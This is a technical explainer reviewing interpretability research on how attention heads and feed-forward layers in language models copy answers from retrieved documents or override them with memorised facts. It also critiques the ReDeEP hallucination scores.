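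The 2025 study used these heads' attention to rank documents by relevance, and in many settings this worked better than dedicated retrieval models. But the score is measured only while the model reads the question, before it generates any of the answer, so it can show that a head located the passage about Chang'e-6 but not that the head copied 1,935.3 into the answer. The researchers acknowledge that they do not fully understand why these heads work so well.

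### Scoring what a head writes

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measure how much a head adds to the logit of the correct answer. Their method, LOCOS, starts with the contribution from a single position j in the context:

φ(j) = a(j) · x(j) · W_V · W_O · u_y

Here a(j) is the last position's attention weight on position j, and u_y is the column of W_U for the correct token y. The formula resembles an entry of the OV table multiplied by an attention weight, except that it uses x(j), the residual-stream vector the head reads, instead of the token's original embedding.

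Gema and colleagues then compare the needle with the rest of the text. If the needle has m tokens and the last position can attend to N tokens in total, they compute

Φ⁺ = Σ φ(j), over the positions in the needle

Φ⁻ = m / (N − m) · Σ φ(j), over all other positions

The factor m / (N − m) scales the contribution of the rest of the text down to that of a passage of the needle's length. The head's score is the average of Φ⁺ − Φ⁻ over all steps where the model generates a correct answer token. The method excludes trials where the output contains half or less of the correct answer.

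The comparison removes the effect of heads that promote a common word regardless of what they read. In an example with made-up numbers, the last position can attend to 3,000 tokens, 12 of which are in the needle. The needle adds 4.7 to the logit of the answer, and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3. Scaled down to 12 tokens, the 58.3 becomes 0.23, so the difference is about 4.5. A high score means that a needle token contributes much more than an average token, but the needle may still supply only a small part of the total, as it does here.

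Gema and colleagues designed LOCOS for questions that share no words with the passage that answers them, and took these questions from the NoLiMa benchmark. For example, the question might be who has been to Paris, and the passage might be that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower. Gema and colleagues imagine two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the model is about to write "Yuki". Head A puts an attention weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Head B puts a weight of only 0.08 on it but adds 1.3 to the logit. A test based on attention would select head A, while LOCOS would select head B.

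A model can't infer the name Yuki from the Eiffel Tower, so the name has to be in the context. If head B reads the name at the landmark's position, a head in an earlier layer presumably copied it there. Answering such a question may therefore involve ordinary copying in an earlier layer, followed by a head that reads the copied name from a different token. The retrieval score of Wu and colleagues would miss that last step. In one comparison by Gema and colleagues, the highest retrieval score fell from 0.97 on literal questions to 0.03 on NoLiMa.

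LOCOS measures how much a head raises the correct token's logit, but not how much it raises competing tokens' logits. A head that adds 4 points to both "9" and "7" scores well even though it doesn't help the model choose between them. The trace and the eigenvalue test share this weakness, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

The formula also treats each head's output as though it went straight to the final scores. Later heads can amplify or cancel that output, and a feed-forward layer can give it an effect on the answer that it didn't have directly. The formula therefore favours heads near the end of the network. In Qwen3-8B, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads are all in layers 29 to 34 of 36. He et al. found that the base version of this model also needed a group of layers around layer 20 to copy names. Heads there could be essential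 to later layers and still receive a low LOCOS score.

Gema and colleagues checked their results with activation patching, which does capture effects through later layers. They moved the output of one head at a time from a run with the needle into a run where the needle was missing or scrambled. The most effective heads were again mostly in the later layers, but only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in the LOCOS top ten. They therefore regard the LOCOS heads as important as a group and do not claim that each one is important individually.

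### What happens when researchers disable the heads

When Wu and colleagues disabled 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50. Disabling 50 random heads did much less damage. With only the strongest retrieval heads disabled, the models' answers often included only part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park. With more heads disabled, the models began to produce made-up answers, for example that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to visit the Golden Gate Bridge.

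They then tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on a task closer to retrieval-augmented generation. They had GPT-4 write questions and answers based on individual paragraphs from recent news articles, which Mistral was unlikely to have seen in training. Disabling retrieval heads reduced the F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% and 23.1% in the reported results. Disabling random heads had no significant effect.

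When the same model wrote out its reasoning before answering, disabling the heads also made it do much worse on tests of general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and questions that combine several facts. It often missed important information in the question. Disabling the heads made little difference when the model gave only the final answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that direct answers come mostly from memory, whereas written reasoning requires the model to keep referring back to the question and its own earlier steps.

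Gema and colleagues disabled heads in a different way. At every step, they replaced a head's query with an average one, so that its attention no longer depended on what the model was looking for. The head still wrote to the residual stream, but it read from all over the text. They measured the answers with ROUGE-L, which compares the longest sequence of words shared with the correct answer to the length of that answer. On 800 new NoLiMa questions, the results for Qwen3-8B were as follows:

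| Heads disabled in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Random heads, 5 to 50 | 0.358 to 0.402 |
| 50 with the highest retrieval scores on NoLiMa questions | 0.337 |
| 50 with the highest retrieval scores on literal questions | 0.292 |
| 50 from a version of LOCOS that uses only attention | 0.148 |
| 50 from LOCOS | 0.000 |

The attention-only version compares the needle with the rest of the text as LOCOS does, but uses a(j) in place of φ(j). It has about half of LOCOS's advantage over the retrieval score in this model, so that part of the gain came from measuring attention to the whole needle instead of looking for an exact match, and the rest came from measuring what the heads write.

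The other half of the advantage did not appear in every model. In Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, the two versions did about equally well. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version was better with larger sets of heads. Disabling the top 20 heads it selected reduced ROUGE-L to 0.118, while disabling the top 20 selected by LOCOS reduced it only to 0.369. Gema and colleagues tried to correct for the effects of later layers with a tuned lens, a learned version of the logit lens. This closed much of the gap for the largest sets but made results worse for smaller ones. They conclude that attention identified the important heads in this model better than any of their measures of what the heads write.

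The main result may be circular, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the right answer, so disabling them is bound to lower it. To test this, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as adding to the correct logit mainly from outside the needle. Performance stayed near its normal level. But a score can also be negative because a head lowers the logit of the answer when it reads the needle. If the 50 included such heads, disabling them could have helped the model and hidden some of the damage from losing the others. Disabling random heads is a cleaner control for the number of heads disabled, but it does not address the circularity.

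The heads seem to matter specifically for using the context. With LOCOS heads disabled, the models could still match cities to countries, answer popular trivia questions and do simple addition and subtraction about as well as before. Those prompts were only a sentence long, though, so the results don't rule out that disabling the heads disrupts the processing of long inputs in general. Disabling them also made five of the six models worse at finding literal needles, although the effect was smaller than on indirect questions.

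The results varied more on two other benchmarks. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, and BABILong questions ask where an object is after a long series of movements. Disabling 50 LOCOS heads reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Disabling random heads changed accuracy by at most 0.05 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Disabling LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in only six of the 12. On MuSiQue, disabling heads with high retrieval scores reduced accuracy more than disabling LOCOS heads in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. On BABILong, disabling those high-scoring heads slightly improved the accuracy of three models.

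Removal experiments can also underestimate a head's role because other heads may compensate, as they did for the name movers in GPT-2 small. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post on copy suppression in GPT-2, attributes some but not all of this compensation to heads that lower the score of a token other heads have already promoted. When a researcher disables the copying, these heads have nothing left to suppress, and part of the lost score returns. Disabling a large group of heads at once reduces the problem but makes it harder to tell what any one head contributed.

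### Why needing a head does not mean that it failed

A copying head raises the logit of the token it reads. The eigenvalue test comes closest to measuring this, at least for heads in early layers, where the token embeddings have changed little. A retrieval head's high score shows that it attends to the right token, but it may not copy anything. LOCOS heads do promote the answer, but they may do so after reading a different token. A stricter test would sum φ(j) only over document positions that hold the answer token. For the lunar figure, this would show how much a head adds to the logit of "9" by reading the "9" in the document. The ranking in *ReDeEP* may well include heads that pass such a test, but the printed formula doesn't guarantee this, because it ignores whether a head promotes or suppresses what it reads.

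Removing heads, however they were selected, shows only whether the model needs them. Suppose a model answers 1,731 grams instead of 1,935.3 when its copying heads are disabled. If the intact model makes the same mistake, these heads have not necessarily failed. They may have added their usual 5 points to the logit of "9" while the feed-forward layers added 6 to that of "7". Testing this would require comparing the same heads in similar cases with right and wrong answers. One could then insert their output from a right answer into a run that went wrong and see whether the error disappears.

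Gema and colleagues selected heads using only trials that the model had answered at least partly correctly. Qwen3-8B also made many errors with every head working, scoring only 0.401, but the researchers did not examine what the heads did in those cases.

Wu and colleagues also examined errors that models made with all their heads active. When a model answered from the wrong part of the text, its retrieval heads attended to that part. When it invented an answer, they mostly attended to the first token of the text, which carries little information. In both cases the heads had not attended to the needle, whereas Sun and colleagues argue that models mostly lose information after the heads have attended to it. Wu and colleagues do not report how common each pattern was. They also chose facts that the models did not already know, so no memorised answer like 1,731 grams competed with the text.

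## What inside the model works against a copied token?

A model that has memorised a different answer can write the wrong digit even when a copying head reads the right one and promotes it. Every attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output to the same residual stream, and the logits depend on the total. The table gives invented contributions at the last "1" of the Chang'e-6 answer, where the document has 1,935.3 grams and the model has memorised 1,731.

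| Component | Added to "9" | Added to "7" | Lead of "9" so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to layer 19 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Copying head in layer 20 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Head in layer 24 that reads "Chang'e-6" | 0 | +3 | +1 |
| Head in layer 27 that lowers the digit it reads | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Feed-forward layer 30 | +0.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

The final logits are 4 for "9" and 5.5 for "7", which makes "7" about 4.5 times as probable. The copying head still contributes its 4 points, so a researcher who measured only this head would find nothing wrong with it.

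Lowering the score of "9" by 1.5 points has the same effect on the odds between "9" and "7" as raising the score of "7" by 1.5 points. But it also improves the odds of every other digit against "9" by a factor of about 4.5. If the model had no memorised figure, a suppressing head could still shift the answer towards a digit that neither the document nor the model's memory supports.

### Copy suppression

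GPT-2 small contains a head that lowers the score of what it reads. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 7 in layer 10, or L10H7, one of the two heads that lowered the score of the correct name in the sentences about Mary and John. They describe its main role in three steps:

1. Earlier layers favour a next token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
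2. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. Its OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

L10H7's query depends on the token that earlier layers predict, whereas an induction head would compute its query from the current token, "and". McDougall and colleagues calculated L10H7's attention score for pairs of predicted tokens and tokens in the text. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the score was highest when the two were the same. They also calculated the head's OV table, using the output of the first feed-forward layer in place of the raw embeddings. For 84.70% of tokens, the token the head read was among the ten whose logits it lowered most.

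To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers removed everything else it does. At each point in a text, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next. From that output, they kept only the part that lowered the logit of the token being read. They compared the resulting predictions with those of the intact model using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

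share explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(average output)

The denominator is the divergence after replacing the head's direct contribution with its average. The result was 76.9% on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. The researchers do not explain exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly, and they do not know why models develop such heads.

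Suppression can improve predictions because earlier layers often favour repetition where the text does not repeat. One of the researchers' examples is a sentence about millions of Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords. After "easy-to-guess", the earlier layers favour a second "Adobe", and L10H7 lowers its score, which makes "passwords" more likely. Across ordinary text, the head reduces the model's prediction error.

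A correct figure in a retrieved document meets the same conditions for suppression as an unwanted repetition, because it is in the context and earlier layers predict it. Stronger copying could therefore lead to stronger suppression. McDougall and colleagues found such a link in the sentences about two names. When they disabled the three name-mover heads, L10H7 and the other suppressing head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

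Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found the same two heads at work when a prompt contradicted the model's memory. Their prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave "Google" a higher score than "Apple", or the equivalent, in 96% of 10,000 prompts. For each component, the researchers calculated

Δ = points added to the false answer − points added to the true answer

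The attention layers almost always had a larger effect on this difference than the feed-forward layers. L10H7 and L11H10 together supplied about 70% of the negative contributions from all heads, which made them the main ones favouring "Apple". They favoured it by attending to "Google" and lowering its score by about one point each. Disabling both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

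Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention weights on "Google" by five, and the model favoured the true answer in about half of the prompts. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to about half. Because increasing these heads' attention to the prompt made the models rely on it less, a head that attends strongly to the document's answer can work against that answer.

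The evidence for suppression in newer models is weaker. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, but found that the heads of Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialised. One head in layer 27 contributed heavily to the false answer, while several heads contributed to the true answer. It is still unclear whether this model has a close counterpart to L10H7.

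Dotsinski and colleagues also found problems with the prompts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that each model knew, but even without the false statement, GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. The main findings still held after Dotsinski and colleagues corrected this. In some categories, the subject of the sentence contained the true answer, as "Apple A5" would in a question about who developed it, so a model could copy the supposedly memorised answer from the prompt.

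*Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* compares these results with another earlier study of conflicting prompts and concludes that heads favouring the true answer do so through general copy suppression. If so, they suppress copied tokens whether or not the copied statement is true, and could lower the score of a correct 1,935.3 just as they lower that of "Google".

### Feed-forward layers as memory

The usual account of where the rival answer comes from treats feed-forward layers as key-value memories. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, adopt this view from a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues. Leaving out constant terms, the output of such a layer is

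FFN(x) = Σₘ f(x · kₘ) · vₘ

Here x is the running vector at one position, kₘ is a learned key and vₘ is its value. The function f reduces most negative matches to roughly zero. Suppose a key responds to the weight of the Chang'e-6 samples, f outputs 2 for that match, and the dot product of the key's value with the unembedding column for "7" is 1.5. This key-value pair then adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the logit of "7".

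The calculation assumes the matching happens at the last position, where the model chooses the next token. But a feed-forward layer can also add a memorised fact to the vector at an earlier mention of the subject, and an attention head must then carry that fact to the last position.

Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, prompts like "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:" and set the outputs of several neighbouring layers to zero. Disabling early feed-forward layers greatly changed the probability of the model's answer, while disabling late ones had little or no effect. At the last position, attention in the middle and late layers was crucial. When the researchers converted each layer's output into token scores, the attention layers' top token matched the final answer much more often than the feed-forward layers' did.

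The researchers also prevented the last position from attending to particular words. When the model's answer was the memorised "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, and blocking attention to "France" in the false statement made it less probable. The last position apparently retrieved the memorised answer from the prompt's mention of France. In the lunar case, a passage containing 1,935.3 also has to mention Chang'e-6, and the model could recall 1,731 through that mention.

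Ortu and colleagues found related evidence in GPT-2 small. The first feed-forward layer raised the true answer's average score from 0.9 to 1.93 at the subject's position in the prompt's second sentence. Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed that the subject was the strongest early source of the true answer in this model, but in Pythia-6.9B the words expressing the relation, such as "was developed by", mattered more. Both studies used the logit lens, which is least reliable in early layers, so neither establishes where the fact is stored.

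Attention heads can therefore deliver memorised answers, even if feed-forward layers originally supplied them. *ReDeEP* measures parametric knowledge only in the feed-forward layers. Such a measure would miss the direct contribution of the head that reads "Chang'e-6" in the table at the start of this section, although that head adds twice as much to "7" as feed-forward layer 30 does.

### Memory heads and context heads

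Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, searched for heads that favour either the memorised answer or the one in the prompt. They made 62,992 prompts that paired a country with a false capital, such as one that gives London as the capital of Poland and then asks for the capital. They compared how much each head's output added to the logits of "Warsaw" and "London". They called heads that consistently favoured the memorised city "memory heads" and those that favoured the city in the prompt "in-context heads".

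Pythia-1.4B originally gave the city from the prompt in 26% of cases and the memorised one in 43%. Multiplying the value vectors of a single memory head by −0.7 raised the share of answers from the prompt to 86.2% and lowered the share of memorised answers to 4%.

Yu and colleagues describe this as turning the head down, but a negative multiplier reverses its output. If the head normally added 3 points to "Warsaw", it would now subtract 2.1. The experiment shows that reversing one head can change the answer, but not that this head alone was responsible for the memorised answer. Strengthening an in-context head had a much weaker effect, especially when the city in the prompt appeared often in the training data.

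The memory head was also specialised. Many of the tokens its weights promoted were geographical terms. When the researchers used the same head and multiplier on CounterFact, a set of facts about many subjects, the model gave fewer answers of both kinds and more invalid ones. A head that supplies capitals may play no part in recalling unrelated facts, such as the weight of lunar samples.

Even the behaviour these heads were meant to explain depends on the model. In the original study, models were more likely to answer from memory when the country appeared often in the training data. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same effect in most of the models they tested, but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B.

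Jin and colleagues disabled larger groups of heads, typically about 5% of the total. To score a head, they ran the model on "The capital of France is Rome" and on a version with a placeholder instead of "Rome", each followed by the question. They inserted the head's output from the placeholder run into the original run, kept all other heads' outputs fixed, and measured how the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris" changed. To make models use the context more, they disabled the heads whose normal output reduced this preference most. Across eight models, the average share of answers from the context rose from 50.3% to 88.8%. When they used a similar test to make models rely more on memory, the share of memorised answers rose from 49.7% to 93.7%.

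The test for increasing context use finds heads that work against "Rome" when "Rome" is in the prompt. A head that only recalled "Paris" from "France" would produce nearly the same output in both runs and score close to zero. Some of the disabled heads may therefore be copy-suppression heads. This would explain why disabling them makes the model use the answer in the context so much more, but the published scores do not distinguish suppression from recall that becomes stronger when a competing answer is present.

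### How clean is the division?

Jin and colleagues suggest that memory heads and context heads may play mutually exclusive roles when memory and context conflict. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtiba and colleagues, 2025) partly supports this division. It examined question answering with retrieved text and traced answers back to individual heads. It identified in-context heads, which process instructions and retrieve relevant information from the prompt, and parametric heads, which hold knowledge about how entities are related. Changing the attention weights of these heads influenced the answers. The grouping resembles the earlier one, but "in-context head" covers more than copying because it also includes processing instructions.

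*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that the same component can contribute to both contextual and memorised answers, contrary to the idea that these roles are exclusive. The paper calls this superposition and argues that it limits simple interventions, such as permanently strengthening or weakening a component. The experiments covered 11 datasets and six model architectures, a much wider range than prompts about capitals.

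Such overlap is possible because a head's effect depends on where it attends as well as on its OV circuit. A head whose OV circuit promotes capital cities might add 4 points to "Paris" when it attends fully to "France", and 5 points to "Rome" when it attends fully to "Rome". If it puts a weight of 0.3 on "France" and 0.6 on "Rome", it adds 1.2 points to "Paris" and 3 to "Rome", so a researcher would classify it as a context head. If the two attention weights are swapped, it adds 2.4 points to "Paris" and 1.5 to "Rome", which makes it a memory head even though its parameters are the same. Disabling the head would remove both contributions.

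These findings are compatible if the labels describe what a head does on average in a particular set of prompts, but they conflict if a label is meant to hold for every text. Jin and colleagues warn that the heads they identified may have other functions and that disabling them could damage the model's other abilities. We cannot tell from *ReDeEP*'s "copying head" label alone whether a head promotes the document's answer, a memorised answer or both in a given case.

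### From one-sentence prompts to documents

Most of these experiments place one false sentence directly before a question, so researchers know both candidate answers in advance and can measure how each component affects them. But the similarity between the sentence and the question can encourage copying. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated "iPhone was developed by" with a question, the score of the false answer fell markedly. Some of the apparent reliance on context came from completing a repeated sentence, which an induction head can do without identifying the relevant fact.

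In one experiment, Jin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the short statements about capitals as documents, and the longer text changed the balance even more. The table shows the percentage of answers that came from the context before and after they disabled the heads that worked against the context. They had selected these heads using only the short statements.

| Model | Short statement, intact | Short statement, heads disabled | Document, intact | Document, heads disabled |
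|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 62.5 | 99.3 | 56.9 | 98.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 53.7 | 97.4 | 4.0 | 73.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39.4 | 92.1 | 25.0 | 75.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 46.6 | 81.7 | 25.2 | 30.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 40.3 | 76.1 | 35.4 | 33.3 |

Sun and colleagues looked for copying heads in Llama-2-7B. When the false capital was in a document, the model answered from memory in 95.5% of cases. Telling it to follow the context raised the share of answers taken from the context to 96.6% for short statements, but lowered it to 2.2% for documents. Disabling the selected heads raised the share for documents to 73.4%, so the model could still use the information in most of them.

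In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, disabling the heads when documents were in the context reduced memorised answers from 74.8% to 34.4%, but answers from the documents rose by less than five percentage points. More than a third of the answers matched neither the model's memory nor the documents. Reducing memorised answers was evidently not enough for this model to find or copy the document's answer reliably.

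Jin and colleagues also used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, with five retrieved passages for each, at least one of them relevant. Disabling 3% of heads increased the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 52.2% in GPT-2 XL, from 54.8% to 58.6% in GPT-J and from 51.4% to 55.4% in OPT-2.7B. These gains are much smaller than those on questions about capitals. Many errors here may have other causes, such as reading the wrong passage, and the questions were not chosen specifically to conflict with an answer the model had memorised.

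The experiments with capitals selected facts that the model knew and contradicted them with falsehoods. In the RAG cases that Sun and colleagues study, the document is accurate, and the model may know little about its subject. A preference for "Paris" over a false "Rome" is weak evidence that the same model would reject a plausible new figure for lunar samples. The short prompts can show that a copied answer sometimes loses to a memorised one and identify components that change the outcome, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary retrieval.

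In a long answer, each token the model writes also becomes part of the context, where induction heads can copy it and suppressing heads can lower its score. If the model writes 1,731 in its first sentence, heads can copy that error later in the answer. If it writes the correct figure, 1,935.3, that figure now appears twice in the context, and experiments with one-word answers can't show whether the model will get it right again three sentences later.

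## What is the evidence linking copying heads to hallucination despite correct sources?

Sun and colleagues studied full-length answers that a model wrote from accurate documents, with no false statements planted in the prompt. They released the work in October 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They devised one score for attention heads and another for feed-forward layers, then compared the scores for truthful and hallucinated responses. They also disrupted some of these components to see how much the model's good answers got worse.

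### The responses

The model was Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each. The responses came from the training set of RAGTruth, which contains 15,090 responses from six models, according to *LUMINA* (2025). Each model responded once to every prompt, so about 2,515 of the responses are from Llama-2-7B-chat.

RAGTruth covers three tasks. In question answering, the model received a question about daily life and three retrieved passages. In data-to-text writing, it described a restaurant or nightlife venue using customer reviews and a JSON record, which lists field names and their values. The third task was to summarise a news article. Only the question-answering task closely resembles the question about lunar samples.

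The annotators marked passages within each response, but Sun and colleagues used one label for the whole response, 0 for truthful and 1 for hallucinated. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) derives such a label from the same collection by counting a response as hallucinated if it contains any marked passage, whatever its type. Under this rule, a long answer with one wrong percent sign gets the same label as one the model invented entirely. Whole-response labels are more reliable, though. Niu and colleagues report that their two annotators agreed in 91.8% of cases on whole responses and 78.8% on passages.

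### The External Context Score

The External Context Score (ECS) is meant to capture both whether a head attends to the right part of the document and whether the model keeps and uses what it finds there. Sun and colleagues calculate it for every head at every token of the response:

1. They take the head's attention weights on the tokens of the retrieved text and select the 10% of tokens with the highest weights.
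2. They average the last-layer vectors at the selected positions. This gives a single vector, e.
3. They calculate the cosine similarity between e and the last-layer vector at the current position.

As formulas, with I for the set of selected positions and x(j) for the last-layer vector at position j:

e = (1 / |I|) · Σ x(j), over all j in I

ECS(n) = e · x(n) / (‖e‖ · ‖x(n)‖)

‖e‖ is the length of the vector e. The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A head's score for a response is its average score over the response's tokens.

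Suppose a document has 20 tokens, so the head selects two, and each vector has three numbers. The vectors at the selected positions are (4, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0), which average to (3, 1, 0). If the vector at the current position is (1, 1, 0), its dot product with the average is 4. The lengths of the average and the current vector are about 3.16 and 1.41, and their product is about 4.47, so the score is 4 / 4.47, or about 0.89.

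The head is involved only in step 1, where it selects the tokens. Its output is not a term in the score, since neither W_V nor W_O appears in the formulas. For example, two heads in the same layer could both attend mainly to the "9" in 1,935.3 and select the same tokens, while one adds 4 points to the logit of "9" and the other subtracts 1.5. Both would have the same ECS. Their outputs do affect the last-layer vectors, but so do those of every other head and feed-forward layer in the model.

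The calculation also uses the attention weights only in step 1, to select 10% of the tokens. Sun and colleagues chose 10% to ensure that the selection included the tokens that receive the most attention while keeping some variety. In a document of 300 tokens, a head selects 30. Even if it puts a weight of 0.8 on a copied "9" and almost nothing on the other 29, the "9" supplies only a thirtieth of the average, so the other tokens largely determine the score.

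A further difficulty is that the model uses the last-layer vector at each position to predict the next token. At the final "1" of the answer, this vector should favour "9". A copying head would attend to the document's "9", but the last-layer vector there should favour "3", the next digit of 1,935.3, so the head can copy perfectly without making the two vectors similar. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work that used such vectors to represent the meaning of tokens, so vectors from two passages about lunar samples may well resemble each other. But ECS would then measure similarity of content rather than the copying of a particular token.

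### The Parametric Knowledge Score

The Parametric Knowledge Score (PKS) applies to feed-forward layers. Sun and colleagues use the logit lens on the residual stream just before and just after a layer, which gives two probability distributions for the next token, p and q. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

PKS = ½ · D(p ‖ m) + ½ · D(q ‖ m)

where m is the average of p and q, and D is the KL divergence. The score is 0 if the layer leaves the distribution unchanged, and it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. Averaging over the tokens gives the layer's score for the response.

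For example, suppose that only "9" and "7" are possible. Before the layer, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Afterwards they are 0.2 and 0.8. The average distribution is 0.5 and 0.5, and each of the two divergences is

0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19

so PKS is 0.19. If the layer had instead changed the probabilities from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.2, PKS would also be 0.19. The score measures how much a layer changes the prediction, regardless of whether the change favours the document's digit or the remembered one. A layer that adds a memorised fact can even score close to zero if the model was already about to write that fact.

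Sun and colleagues acknowledge that both scores may be inexact, calling them "intuitive proxies" that fit existing research well enough for their analysis. But when they interpret the results, they treat ECS as the model's use of the document and PKS as the amount of memorised knowledge a layer adds.

### Differences between truthful and hallucinated responses

Sun and colleagues compared each head's average ECS on truthful and hallucinated responses. The truthful average was higher for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. They also correlated each head's ECS with the hallucination label across all responses, and for most heads a lower ECS was associated with hallucination. They conclude that the model tends to use the document less when it hallucinates.

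They compared these results with each head's copying-head score, which they had calculated from the head's weights. Across the 1,024 heads, the score correlated at 0.41 with the size of the ECS difference and at 0.46 with the strength of the head's link to hallucination. They infer from this that the heads associated with hallucination are often copying heads.

Each data point in the 0.46 correlation is a head, so the figure means that heads with higher copying-head scores tend to have a stronger link to hallucination. It does not measure the correlation between the behaviour of copying heads and hallucination. Squaring the two correlations gives 0.17 and 0.21, so the copying-head score accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation between heads in the strength of that link.

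As printed, the copying-head score is lowest for the strongest copying heads, so a positive correlation would mean that these heads have a weaker link to hallucination. Sun and colleagues presumably reversed the order before calculating the correlations, but the paper doesn't say so. Some of the correlation may also come from suppressing heads, which the printed score ranks alongside copying heads.

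Sun and colleagues also use the name "copying heads" for heads they selected in another way. To build their hallucination detector, they first ranked heads by how strongly each head's ECS correlated with hallucination in a validation set. A head may be on that list because of this correlation rather than its OV circuit.

The later feed-forward layers had clearly higher PKS in hallucinated responses, and so did the average over all layers. Sun and colleagues named the late layers most strongly correlated with hallucination "Knowledge FFNs", but they didn't test which facts these layers store. The absolute differences are so small that the researchers scaled them by a factor of ten million to plot them. The differences may be this small because the researchers averaged the divergence over the 32,000 tokens of the vocabulary instead of adding it up, which would shrink every value without affecting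 the comparison.

Their explanation is that the early layers can already produce a truthful answer when the document contains enough information, but memorised knowledge from the later layers can then make the answer false. The same pattern could arise even if memorised knowledge did no harm. When the model repeats a phrase from the document, its prediction may settle early, leaving the late layers little to change. The prediction may settle later when the model writes something that the document doesn't contain, so the late layers would change it more. High PKS would then be a consequence of writing without support from the document.

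### Why do nearly all heads show the difference?

The ECS difference appeared in 98% of heads, including hundreds that no one would classify as copying heads. If hallucinations came from failures in a small set of copying heads, one might expect the difference to be concentrated in that set.

One reason is that all 1,024 scores for a token use the same vector, x(n). In the three-number example, suppose a second head selects positions with the vectors (2, 2, 0) and (0, 4, 0). Their average is (1, 3, 0), so this head's score is also 0.89. If the model then writes something unrelated to the document and x(n) becomes (1, 1, 2), the dot product is still 4 for both heads. But x(n) is now about 2.45 long, so both scores fall to 0.52, although neither head has changed where it attends or what it writes. The 1,006 positive differences are therefore far from independent.

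The label and the score also overlap in meaning. Annotators mark a response as hallucinated when it departs from the source, and ECS measures how closely the response resembles parts of the source, so hallucinated responses should have a lower average ECS whatever caused the departure. ECS could fall because a copying head failed, because a feed-forward layer overrode the output of a working head, or because the model added a sentence on a subject the document never mentions, leaving nothing for a head to copy.

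The two groups of responses also differ in the tasks they come from. The counts below, from Niu and colleagues, cover all of Llama-2-7B-chat's responses in RAGTruth, including those outside the training set.

| Task | Hallucinated | Truthful | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 510 | 479 | 52% |
| Data-to-text writing | 888 | 145 | 86% |
| News summaries | 434 | 509 | 46% |
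| All tasks | 1,832 | 1,133 | 62% |

Descriptions of restaurants and nightlife venues make up 48% of the hallucinated responses but 13% of the truthful ones, so differences between the two groups may partly reflect differences between tasks.

Suppose a head's ECS depends only on the task. It is 0.20 in data-to-text writing, where the source is full of brackets and field names, and 0.26 in the other two tasks. Truthful and hallucinated responses then have the same score within each task, but across the three tasks the average is 0.231 for hallucinated responses and 0.252 for truthful ones. The head would count among the 1,006, although its score is unrelated to hallucination within any task.

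Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) pointed out this imbalance in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They tested a rule that labels every data-to-text response as hallucinated and every other response as truthful. Its AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.73 for one version of the *ReDeEP* detector. They also trained a simple classifier on the last-layer vector at the last token, and it recognised the JSON task perfectly in the test set. ECS uses vectors from the same layer, so it could easily pick up the difference between tasks. Sun and colleagues report their comparison of heads only for the three tasks together, so it is unclear how many of the 1,006 differences would remain within a single task.

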